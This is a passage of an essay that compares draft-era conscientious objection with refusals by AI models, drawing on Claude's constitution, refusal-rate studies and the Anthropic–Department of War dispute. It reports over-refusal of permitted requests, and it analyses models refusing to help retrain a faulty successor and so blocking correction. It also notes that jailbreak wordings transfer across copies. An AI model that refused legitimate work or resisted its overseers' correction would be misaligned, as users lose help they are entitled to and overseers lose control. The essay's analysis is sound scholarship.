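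Justice William Douglas, the only dissenter, thought the First Amendment protected selective objectors as well as pacifists. He quoted Francisco Victoria, a sixteenth-century Dominican, who wrote that a man convinced a war was unjust "ought not to serve in it, even on the command of his prince". Negre's position therefore had a long religious history. It was hard to explain why the law should exempt a Quaker who followed his church's teaching on war but not a Catholic who did the same.

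### Could draft boards have judged selective objectors?

Malament thinks the Court confused what a man believes with how sincerely he believes it. By 1971, *Seeger* and *Welsh* had made sincerity the main question for pacifists too. A board could ask a selective objector what he knew about the war he opposed, which might make his sincerity easier to test. A board would have difficulty judging a man who refused to fight in Vietnam only to save rare plants in the Mekong Delta, but it would also have difficulty judging one who opposed all war for the sake of plants.

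He gives similar answers to the Court's other worries. Some British socialists opposed the Second World War at first and may have changed their minds when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, but that does not show they had been insincere. Boards already reviewed medical and occupational deferments regularly and could do the same for objectors. An educated man with a good adviser would have an advantage whichever kind of objection he claimed.

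Malament is right that the two kinds of claim are similar in principle, though selective objectors would have been somewhat harder to judge in practice. A lifelong pacifist can show that he held his beliefs before the war began, while an objector to a new war may have formed his opinion recently. An unpopular war would also produce many more applicants, and the boards were already overloaded. But these are reasons to doubt the whole system of conscience tests, because if boards could not reliably recognise sincerity, they were also making mistakes about pacifists.

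The Court's concern about manpower was the weakest of its reasons. In April 1967, the month Gillette applied for exemption, a government adviser told the Senate that the draft had to choose 110,000 men from 730,000 available. About 85 percent of the 730,000 could have objected without leaving the army short. Judge Charles Wyzanski had considered the need for manpower in an earlier case, *United States v. Sisson*. He accepted that the state might conscript anyone "in the last extremity", but thought a limited war with no fighting at home was nowhere near that point.

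Haile also dismisses the manpower concern, and shows that recognised objectors made up no more than a quarter of one percent of registrants in any year from 1965 to 1973. But he is wrong to call the increase after *Seeger* and *Welsh* negligible, because by his own figures the number more than tripled, from 11,000 in 1965 to 37,000 in 1971. His figure for 1972 is 10,000, far below the 65,000 implied by the ratio of exemptions to inductions, so the two sources must be counting different groups. No count of pacifists can show how many men would have claimed a selective exemption if the law had offered one.

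Britain did offer a selective exemption, and about 0.8 percent of its registrants applied during the Second World War. Malament believed that American men applied more often in 1971, under a stricter rule. He puts the 34,202 recognised American objectors at 1.11 percent of registrants, but they were only about 0.2 percent of Haile's total of 16.1 million. If 40 to 60 percent of applicants succeeded, as Malament estimated, between 0.35 and 0.53 percent of registrants had applied, which is lower than the British rate. A selective exemption may therefore attract more claims, but Britain's did not attract enough to threaten the army. The number could have been much higher in a war as unpopular as Vietnam.

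### Haile's case for reopening *Gillette*

Congress changed the legal test in 1993 with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act. The government may now substantially burden someone's religious practice only if it has a compelling interest and uses the least restrictive means of serving it. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court applied the Act to business owners who objected on religious grounds to paying for certain contraceptives. The dissenting justices predicted a great many similar claims, but the majority was not persuaded because the government had offered no evidence that they would follow.

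Haile argues that selective objectors should win under this test. Refusing induction carries up to five years in prison, a substantial burden, and he thinks the government can achieve its aims without forcing objectors into combat. His argument is strongest for a religious objector like Negre. A secular objector would have to convince the courts to extend the Act to moral beliefs, as the Supreme Court did with the draft law in *Welsh*.

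Courts applying the Act consider what the government gains by enforcing a rule against the particular objector. As Haile says, one more soldier makes practically no difference to a wartime army. If judges considered each man separately, every objector would win, even if together they left the army short. It is the opposite mistake to treat one man's refusal as if everyone were refusing, as the generalisation argument does. Haile reads *Hobby Lobby* as a compromise, under which a court would ask whether the government needs selective objectors, as a group, to fight. That is the right question, but nobody can know the size of the group before a war begins.

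### Integrity or a say over policy

These disputes rest on a disagreement about what an exemption is for. It may only protect a person's integrity, so that he does not have to kill against his conscience while the war goes on without him, or it may also give him some say in whether his country fights.

The Court in *Gillette* suspected that selective objectors wanted a part in the decision to go to war, because it thought they were judging the same political facts that the government had already weighed. Haile replies that a believer in just war uses political facts to reach a religious conclusion, much as a judge applies the law to the facts of a case. He is right that such a conclusion can be religious, but it is still a judgment of the government's decision, and the Court was concerned with who should have final authority over that decision.

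Whether an exemption affects policy depends less on the objector's reasons than on whether the state can replace him. If the state has enough other men, it can exempt a selective objector and still fight the war it planned. If it doesn't, a pacifist's refusal limits the war as much as a selective objector's does. Congress therefore could not keep objectors from influencing policy just by denying exemptions to selective objectors.

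Letting a minority of young men stop a war that most citizens consider necessary is hard to defend on democratic grounds. That objection was weaker in the Vietnam years, because the draft could take men at eighteen and a half, while most states did not let them vote until 21. Many draftees therefore had no part in choosing the government that sent them to fight. Rawls also thought that people were too ready to accept their government's decision to go to war, and that some willingness to refuse was a useful check.

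For most objectors, alternative service separates the aim of keeping their integrity from the aim of ending conscription. A man who only wants to avoid killing can work in a hospital while the army calls up someone else. The Spanish insumisos refused alternative service because they wanted to end conscription, and a right that protects integrity does not entitle anyone to that result. But some people cannot separate their own integrity from what happens after they refuse. An objector may think it wrong to be replaced, as many Quakers thought it wrong to pay for a substitute, and he will not have a clear conscience unless the army leaves his place empty.

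## What changes when the one refusing is an AI model with millions of users?

When one man refuses to fight, the army can usually call up another, but an AI model can give the same refusal to everyone who asks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If one in 100,000 of them made a certain kind of request each week, a model trained to refuse it would turn away almost all of those 12,000 people.

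### Where a model's refusals come from

ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train each model further to give the kinds of answers they want. If a refusal to explain how to make a weapon scores better than an explanation, the training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model then tends to refuse similar requests, including ones its developers never thought of.

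Some developers also write down the principles they want a model to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and the company uses it in training. It acknowledges that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as described.

Other refusals come from a separate filter, which checks the request or the answer and blocks it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with 200 harmful prompts each, and a filter blocked about 2 percent of the requests. Filters can be crude. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) ran thousands of Wikipedia articles through OpenAI's filter. It flagged articles most often for violence, and one passage it flagged was about Joe Biden's family and described the car crash that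 killed his first wife and daughter.

Finally, a model may decline a request because an operator, a business that builds a product on the model, has told it to. Askell and colleagues describe an airline that tells its customer service chatbot not to discuss the weather, presumably so that passengers don't take its remarks as a forecast of delays. Claude should follow such an instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. It would then refuse passengers' questions about the weather for reasons unrelated to conscience.

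Copies of one model tend to treat similar requests alike because they all run on the same weights. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* points out that the copies work in separate conversations and share no memory. Thousands of them can therefore refuse the same request without any contact, whereas human objectors learned from friends and counsellors how to make a claim.

The reasons a model gives do not reliably show why it refused. Li and colleagues found that most of the models they tested mainly gave ethical reasons for refusing rather than citing the company's rules. But training also shapes how a model explains itself. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave length as one reason for refusing to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet Dai and colleagues counted more than 380 times when it repeated longer articles. Draft boards had trouble judging whether a man's stated reasons were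 his real ones, and a model's stated reasons are even harder to check against its past conduct or beliefs.

### A model's refusal and a company's terms of use

A company's terms of use limit how customers may use a model, and a customer who breaks them can lose access even if the model complied with every request. A model can refuse a request that the terms allow, for example because its training made it too cautious. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War was about the company's limits on military use, so it was more like a supplier refusing to sell than a soldier refusing to fight.

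The two kinds of refusal also differ in whom they can restrain. Terms of use limit customers, while a model could in principle refuse its own developer. Askell and colleagues want Claude to do this if Anthropic asks for something seriously wrong. They add the practical reason that people may pretend to be Anthropic to manipulate the model.

### Claude as a conscientious objector

Askell and colleagues use the term "conscientious objector" in three contexts, including the refusal of unethical requests from Anthropic itself and ordinary conversation. In conversation, Claude should make clear when it is declining all or part of a task, though it may keep its reasons to itself. It should not deliberately do poor work while implying that this is its best, like a conscript who pretends to serve while shirking.

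The third context is human control over AI. Claude may refuse to take part in a project it finds morally abhorrent, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape from Anthropic's systems, even when Anthropic wants to pause or retrain it. The closest human equivalent is an objector who refuses to serve but does not resist arrest. However, retraining can remove the objection itself, which prison rarely did to Jehovah's Witnesses.

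This right to object is limited, and Askell and colleagues do not want Claude to use it freely. They write that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and that Claude should not refuse reasonable requests over unlikely harms. They also prefer that Claude raise concerns before starting a task, because stopping halfway can do more harm than either finishing or never starting.

### One answer for everyone who might ask

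A draft board could question each applicant, but a model often has only a short message and no way to check who sent it. Askell and colleagues therefore advise Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. They describe such a response as more like a policy than an individual choice.

Suppose someone asks Claude which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask this are curious or want to stay safe, and the answer is easy to find elsewhere, so Claude should probably give it. A request for step-by-step instructions for making the gas is more suspicious. For some tasks, the possible harm is so great that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer.

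A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose that a share *m* of the people asking would misuse the answer, that each misuse does harm *H*, and that each honest user gains a benefit *B*. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − *m*)*B* > *mH*.

If one user in 1,000 is malicious, answering is worthwhile as long as the harm from one misuse is less than 999 times the benefit to one honest user. The harm from a recipe for a biological weapon would far exceed that limit, while the harm from a warning about bleach would fall below it. When Claude refuses to give the recipe, it turns away 999 honest people to stop one malicious user, and it may tell them that it doesn't suspect them personally.

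OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution is its Model Spec. The 2024 version included a similar case, in which a user says he runs a small shop and asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites this as a harmless request that a model should answer. A shoplifter could send the same message, so OpenAI also had to choose one response for honest and dishonest users.

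The constitution says less about what happens when the chosen policy is wrong. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations" and be harder to correct than one person's. They give this as a reason for Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over taking drastic action on its own, such as reporting a suspected fraud to the authorities. Declining by mistake is usually safer than acting by mistake, but it can also be repeated across conversations. If a model wrongly treats a common medical question as dangerous, everyone who asks it may go without an answer.

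### Replacing the "many hands"

People who seize power illegally have always needed help from soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens. Askell and colleagues note that such attempts become difficult when enough of these people refuse, and they worry that AI could remove this check by doing the work instead. They want Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that a power grab needs, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This applies even if the order comes from Anthropic.

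Their argument is close to Levi's theory that a democratic draft depends on the consent of the people who serve and run it. But Claude's refusal would protect the public only if no comparable model would do the work. Someone planning a coup would look for a model without Claude's principles, just as he would look for loyal troops. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says it has some specialised models that do not fully fit the document.

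### Ten thousand people and ten thousand copies

Even if every copy of a model had good principles, the copies would not provide the same kind of check as a crowd of people. If 10,000 people are given an order and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing, 500 will refuse on average. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 22, so the number refusing will nearly always be between 430 and 570.

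Now suppose the order goes to 10,000 copies of a model that share one rule, and there is a 5 percent chance the rule forbids the order. The average number of refusals is still 500, but either all 10,000 copies refuse or none do, and 95 percent of the time none do.

The number of refusals needed to stop the order determines whether the people or the copies are the better check. The copies have a 5 percent chance of stopping it in either of two cases. The people will almost certainly stop it if 300 refusals are enough, but will almost certainly fail if it can still succeed with 1,000 people refusing. A shared rule is a poor substitute for human refusal when a plan needs nearly everyone's cooperation. It does better when a plan can spare many people, as the American draft could in 1972.

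Most real cases fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two responses, from 0 for independent decisions to 1 for identical ones, the standard deviation for *n* responses with refusal probability *p* is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]).

| Correlation (ρ) | Average refusals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 219 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 690 |
| 1 | 500 | 2,179 |

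Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the number of refusals ten times as variable. People's decisions are correlated too, because they watch the same news and influence their friends, which is why German applications could jump when the Gulf War began. Decisions by copies of a model are probably much more strongly correlated than that, but nobody has measured the correlation for orders of this kind.

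Copies of a model don't behave identically in practice, because users word their requests differently, operators give different instructions, and earlier messages in a conversation affect what the model does next. A model also usually picks each word partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. When Dai and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 100 times to repeat an article on anti-abortion movements, it explicitly refused 75 times. At that rate, a user who sends the request three times has about a 58 percent chance of getting at least one answer that isn't an explicit refusal.

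Similar copies also share weaknesses. A commander who talks one reluctant soldier into obeying still has to persuade the others, but a wording that gets past one copy's training will often work on the rest. An attacker can therefore search for such a wording in private, then use it on as many copies as he likes.

### How uniform are refusals across models?

Pattison and colleagues tested whether models distinguish good rules from bad ones when users want help breaking them. They had an AI model write 1,290 short requests about rules set by 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords. In a control group, the rules were fair and deserved obedience. In the rest, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. The researchers screened out cases in which a reasonable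 person might defend the rule.

They put these requests to 18 model versions from seven families, with no operator instructions and with randomness in the answers set to its minimum. Another model graded the responses, and its judgments of whether a response helped closely matched those of human reviewers.

The models gave usable help in only 24.6 percent of the 19,430 responses about rules that did not deserve obedience. They helped in 4.2 percent of the control cases, so they distinguished between the two groups to some extent. The 75.4 percent of responses in the first group that gave no usable help count as refusals, but many were deflections, such as a sympathetic reply that recommends legal channels. When the researchers excluded requests that called for dangerous knowledge, the models still refused 59.6 percent of the time.

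These refusals are almost the opposite of conscientious objection, because a conscript who objects disobeys an authority, while these models declined to help other people disobey one. The requests for exceptions included conscientious objection, with the example of a pacifist nurse who will not join a military triage exercise. Models helped with only 22.7 percent of the requests for exceptions, the lowest rate among the four kinds of case. A model that refuses readily could therefore make life harder for human objectors.

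The study is less informative about whether models would serve as "many hands". Models were most willing to help people evade a rule when the authority behind it was illegitimate, but even then they helped only 32.9 percent of the time. However, the researchers tested requests from people subject to a rule, not orders from the authority, so a model that will not help a journalist evade a dictator's censors might also refuse to censor the journalist.

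The results show that refusal rates are similar within a company and vary widely between companies. Five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, including small and large ones, helped with 7.7 to 10.8 percent of the requests about bad rules. Grok-4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, helped with 58 percent. It also helped with a third of the control cases, so it was not better at telling good rules from bad. The similar rates among the GPT-5.4 models suggest that one company's choices affect its whole range of models, though they do not prove that those models refused the same requests.

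Variety between companies makes a complete failure of the check less likely. If the 10,000 copies in the example came equally from five companies, each with an independent 5 percent chance of a rule against the order, the chance that at least 2,000 copies refuse would be about 23 percent, up from 5 percent. But variety makes refusal easier to avoid, because a user refused by one company's model can try another's. The 23 percent figure also depends on companies choosing their rules independently, which is unlikely when they face the same laws and copy one another's methods.

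### How quickly can refusals change?

To track refusals over time, Dai and colleagues collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social and political topics. From July to September 2025, they repeatedly asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek to reproduce the articles word for word. Because the articles stayed the same, a change in the refusal rate had to come from the model, its filters or chance.

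Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2 percent for GPT-5 to 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1, as expected for encyclopedia articles. But models from different companies refused different subjects. DeepSeek refused about 31 percent of the articles on topics sensitive in China, compared with 0.4 percent for GPT-5.

Some refusal rates rose suddenly. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's rate for articles on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent. OpenAI had not announced a policy change in either case. The researchers note that the Israel–Gaza conflict and a Texas bill on abortion medication were in the news at the time, but they have no evidence that either caused the increases.

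The percentages make these changes look larger than they were. The researchers kept at most ten articles per topic, so the jump on Israel was no more than about four articles, and the rise for GPT-5 on abortion was two. Models answer partly at random, so changes this small could be chance.

The researchers checked this for abortion by running some of the requests on GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It explicitly refused the article on the history of abortion every time and the main article on abortion 88 times, but never refused an unrelated article on skilled workers. They concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased. The repeated runs make chance an unlikely explanation for the high refusal rates in September, but there were no matching runs from before the change, so the size of the increase is unknown. GPT-4.1 also refused the article on anti-abortion movements in 75 of the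 100 new runs after never refusing it in the regular rounds, so a lack of refusals in those rounds may not mean that refusals were rare.

The models also differed in consistency. Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 repeated 173 of the articles (5.6 percent) on some occasions and refused them on others. DeepSeek did this with seven in English and three in Chinese. The assumption that all copies of a model follow one rule therefore fits DeepSeek's behaviour on this task much better than GPT-4.1's.

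A model's refusals can change faster than conscientious objection did. West German applications for conscientious objector status doubled in 1968, which was fast for a draft, but thousands of men had to decide separately and file a claim, and officials could count the claims as they arrived. A developer can change how a model responds to everyone with a single update, and outsiders may learn of it only if the company announces it or someone keeps running the same tests.

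## What do the conscription episodes imply for AI refusal?

Whoever writes a model's rules partly decides what millions of people can get it to do. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government went to court over a version of that power. The dispute is a useful test of the lessons of conscription, but applying them requires inference because the courts decided the case on procurement law, fair procedure and free speech.

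### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms let the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) use Claude for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

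In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. For example, the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into a picture of anyone's life.

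On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei answered publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

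Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, an under secretary, detailed the Department's case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the company had become increasingly hostile during the negotiations.

Anthropic sued in two courts, under two different procurement laws, and got opposite results.

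| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The government retaliated unlawfully | The exclusion was not retaliation |
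| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful |

Lin did not believe the government feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin held that the Department could choose any supplier it liked but could not punish Anthropic for criticising it.

The appeals court interpreted the same events differently. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that the Department had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy and acted only when negotiations failed. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," he wrote (opinion excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

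The case is not over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

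Also on 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Neither use is among the two exclusions in the court record, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development among the uses the company had allowed.

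### What the case shows about a model's own refusals

Anthropic refused through its contract terms. Lin called them "a purely contractual limit", because the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Department used Claude. The terms could not stop Claude from carrying out a forbidden task, although its training might have. The case is therefore only an analogy for a model's own refusals.

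Claude's own refusals did play a small part. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome. But the Pentagon cited these refusals, along with others it had encountered itself, according to Courthouse News. The appeals court counted Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency as evidence that the Pentagon's fears were reasonable, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

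The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The appeals court majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On that reading, the government could probably also exclude a model for refusals it learned in training, even if the developer's contract allowed every lawful use.

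### Refusal as a check on power

People who want to preserve AI refusal point out that rulers have always needed others to carry out their orders. Rounding up opponents, for example, takes soldiers, clerks and technicians, and some of them may refuse. If AI takes over their work and always obeys, this check will disappear without any legislature voting to remove it. The check can work on a lawful government too. During the Vietnam War, sympathetic juries and lenient draft boards made an unpopular draft harder to enforce.

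On this view, requiring AI to carry out any lawful request gives too little protection against abuse. The law may lag behind what AI makes possible, as Amodei argued about surveillance, and officials planning an abuse will often have a legal theory to justify it. If a developer refuses, those officials at least have to find another supplier or argue their case in public.

Penalties for refusing could discourage developers from setting any limits. Seventeen former national security officials made this argument to the appeals court, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They wrote that no company could keep its safety promises "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

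When many soldiers refuse an order, their separate moral judgments are some evidence that the order is wrong. Refusal by every copy of a model is weaker evidence, because it may show only that a few employees at the developer wrote a particular rule or made a mistake in training.

### Why lawful authorities might decide

The government's supporters argue that elected officials, not a developer, should decide what the military may do. Voters can remove a president and courts can overrule him, but neither chose Anthropic's managers. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk). A company whose limits apply wherever the armed forces use its model has far more influence over policy than a conscript who stays at home.

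AI refusal could also make military systems less reliable. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that the military cannot plan around a vital system if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses. If a model refused during a battle, every unit relying on it could lose its help at once, which would be more disruptive than one soldier refusing to fight.

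This is a strong argument against hidden or unpredictable refusals, but a weaker one against Anthropic's two exclusions, which the Department could read before it signed. It also supports a legislature's decisions better than a department's. Hegseth imposed the "any lawful use" clause through a memorandum in January 2026, so Congress had not debated it as it had debated the draft exemption.

### Refusals that block correction

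Some refusals could be dangerous. Suppose AI models do most of a company's research, and the company discovers that they have picked up bad values and needs their help to train a better successor. If every copy refuses, the company may have nobody else who can do the work, and competition may make it reluctant to shut the models down. The models would then have a lot of influence over what future models value, even without lying or sabotaging anything, just as striking workers have power over an employer who cannot replace them.

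There are early signs of such refusals. In an informal test, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 usually refused to help give another model very different values, while models from other companies usually helped. The test was small, some of its prompts were strange, and Claude helped when a similar request came as an ordinary coding task. The person who ran the test did not yet consider these refusals a problem.

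Retraining puts this concern in conflict with the hope that AI will check abuses of power. A corrupt developer can retrain a model to help with a coup if the model helps change any of its values, but an honest developer can't repair a faulty model that can block retraining. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude decline to take part in work it finds abhorrent but tells it not to resist retraining. Claude's refusals can therefore restrain users and customers, but they restrain Anthropic only while the company needs Claude's help.

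### Slow growth and sudden updates

Conscientious objection mostly grew over years, so governments had time to argue about the law, though they often used that time badly. A model update can make AI refusal widespread suddenly, leaving no time for that debate.

The number of human objectors could also jump when the state changed the rules, as it did when Switzerland ended its hearings. A model update resembles that reform more than the slow change in German attitudes, because both the update and the reform are decisions made by someone in charge. The developer can test the new version before release and tell customers what has changed.

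Unlike ordinary chatbot users, the Department of War already had this kind of warning. Lin found that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers test before using.

The appeals court answered that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Katsas had made the same point at the May hearing, predicting that AI would be totally different in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He was right that the Department would need newer models, and each could bring new refusals. But the Department could test each model and reject a bad version before anyone's life depended on it, which a draft agency could not do with next year's conscripts.

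### Judging sincerity and testing a rule

A draft board had to work out what a man really believed, and its hearings favoured men who spoke well. We can assess a model's refusals without settling whether it has a conscience. The developer can publish the rule it wants the model to follow, and outsiders can send the same request a thousand times to see how the model responds.

However, a model's behaviour may differ from the published rule, and a model such as GPT-4.1 may refuse a request on some occasions but not others. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. Testers can also miss the situations that matter, especially if a real military operation is unlike anything they tried.

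Yet the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Unpredictability therefore gives the government a reason to test every supplier's model, but little reason to single out the one whose maker announces its limits.

A developer's sincerity can still be in question, since a company might call a limit a safety measure when its motive is commercial or political. The appeals court majority thought motive made no difference under the 2018 law. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, would have required deliberate subversion and deception, and she did not think the law covered "honest and upfront enforcement" of a company's restrictions. Her test is easier to apply than a conscience test because a court can compare what a company disclosed with what it did, without having to decide what its managers believed.

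### Who pays for a refusal?

Unlike a Swiss conscript who chooses a longer term of civilian service, a model that refuses loses no wages or free time. Its developer may retrain or replace it, but nobody knows whether the model loses anything that matters when that happens. A penalty for refusing therefore cannot separate a model's serious objections from its trivial ones. Training against unnecessary refusals may reduce their number, but it changes the model rather than giving it a choice like the conscript's.

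The developer can lose money, though. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Its willingness to risk them is a little like the Swiss proof by deed and has the same weakness. It shows that the company cared about its limits but doesn't show why, since a reputation for principle can also attract customers and staff.

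The treatment of conscientious objectors also helps distinguish a fair burden from a punishment. The UN Human Rights Committee accepted longer service for objectors when the state had reasonable grounds for the extra time. By that standard, losing a military contract is a fair result of refusing a customer's terms. Hegseth's attempt to stop every defence contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, looks like a punishment. The exclusion that the appeals court upheld is harder to classify. It covers only the Department's own supply chain, but it labels the company a security risk when the Department could have bought from someone else.

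Users pay as well, and they have usually done nothing wrong. The CDC's researchers bore the cost of Claude's caution until Anthropic fixed it.

### Finding a replacement

A draft could absorb many objectors as long as the army had other men to call. Hegseth made a similar point to Anthropic in February, saying the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Removing Claude was slower. The Department allowed up to 180 days for it, and the military still used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited by Freedom Bunker.

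A state needs thousands of willing soldiers but perhaps only one willing supplier of AI. Suppose that five developers have models good enough for an abusive plan, and that each has a 90 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the plan has a 41 percent chance of going ahead. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65 percent. More competition protects users from one company's excessive caution, but it makes refusal a weaker check on abuse.

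A company that needs to correct a faulty AI system may be unable to bring in a rival's model, either because of secrecy or because only its own models can work with its systems. A refusal by a single model family could then matter as much as a whole generation refusing the draft.

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is the part of the dispute that most resembles conscription, because it would have forced an unwilling company to serve. Lin noted that the threat also contradicted the designation, since the government would have treated Anthropic as both essential to national security and a threat to it. A state is more likely to try to compel service when it has no good substitute, just as the American army tolerated objectors more easily when it had men to spare.

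### Who can answer a refusal?

Legislatures in the United States, West Germany and Switzerland responded to mass objection by changing the law. These changes did not always work, but citizens could see who had made them and argue for different ones.

An AI developer can respond to unwanted refusals much faster than a government can respond to conscientious objectors, because it can retrain the model. Whether it does may depend on who complains. The CDC could contact Anthropic directly and got its problem fixed. An individual whom a chatbot wrongly refuses can rephrase the question or try a competitor, but generally can't appeal the refusal the way an American draft registrant could appeal to his state board.

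In the Anthropic dispute, the government used two procurement laws that Congress wrote to protect the government's supply chain. Neither specifies which military tasks an AI model may refuse. Congress could settle more of the question by banning the surveillance that worried Amodei, which would make the company's exclusion of it less important, or by requiring suppliers to accept all lawful uses. Either law would have more democratic authority than a deal made by email between Amodei and Michael. But new wording may not produce the intended behaviour, as Congress found when it failed to undo *Seeger* in 1967. A developer would still have to train a model to follow the legal rule, and the training might not fully succeed.

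### Narrow and published grounds

Anthropic's two exclusions are examples of narrow grounds for refusal that a customer knows in advance. Experience with the Vietnam draft supports publishing such grounds. Selective Service did not send its boards instructions after *Seeger*, and some men never applied because they misunderstood the law. Clear grounds would let customers plan and let outsiders notice when a model refuses something outside them.

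However, even narrow wording can come to be interpreted broadly. The Supreme Court extended "religious training and belief" to cover men with no religion, and "mass surveillance" could be stretched in the same way. A developer would need to give examples of what the rule does and does not cover. Publishing a rule also helps people get around it. German objectors learned standard answers to the panels' questions, and a user who knows a model's rule can disguise a forbidden request. The human case offers little guidance on this problem, because a disguise that works on one copy of a model may work on every copy.

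The grounds for refusal should also depend on what the refusal would block. A developer can reasonably give a model more freedom to refuse to help someone seize power than to refuse to help fix its own faults. Draft law similarly let a man refuse to carry a weapon but not refuse to register. The distinction is harder to apply to a model because a corrupt developer could describe removing a safeguard as fixing a fault.

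### Referring hard cases to a person

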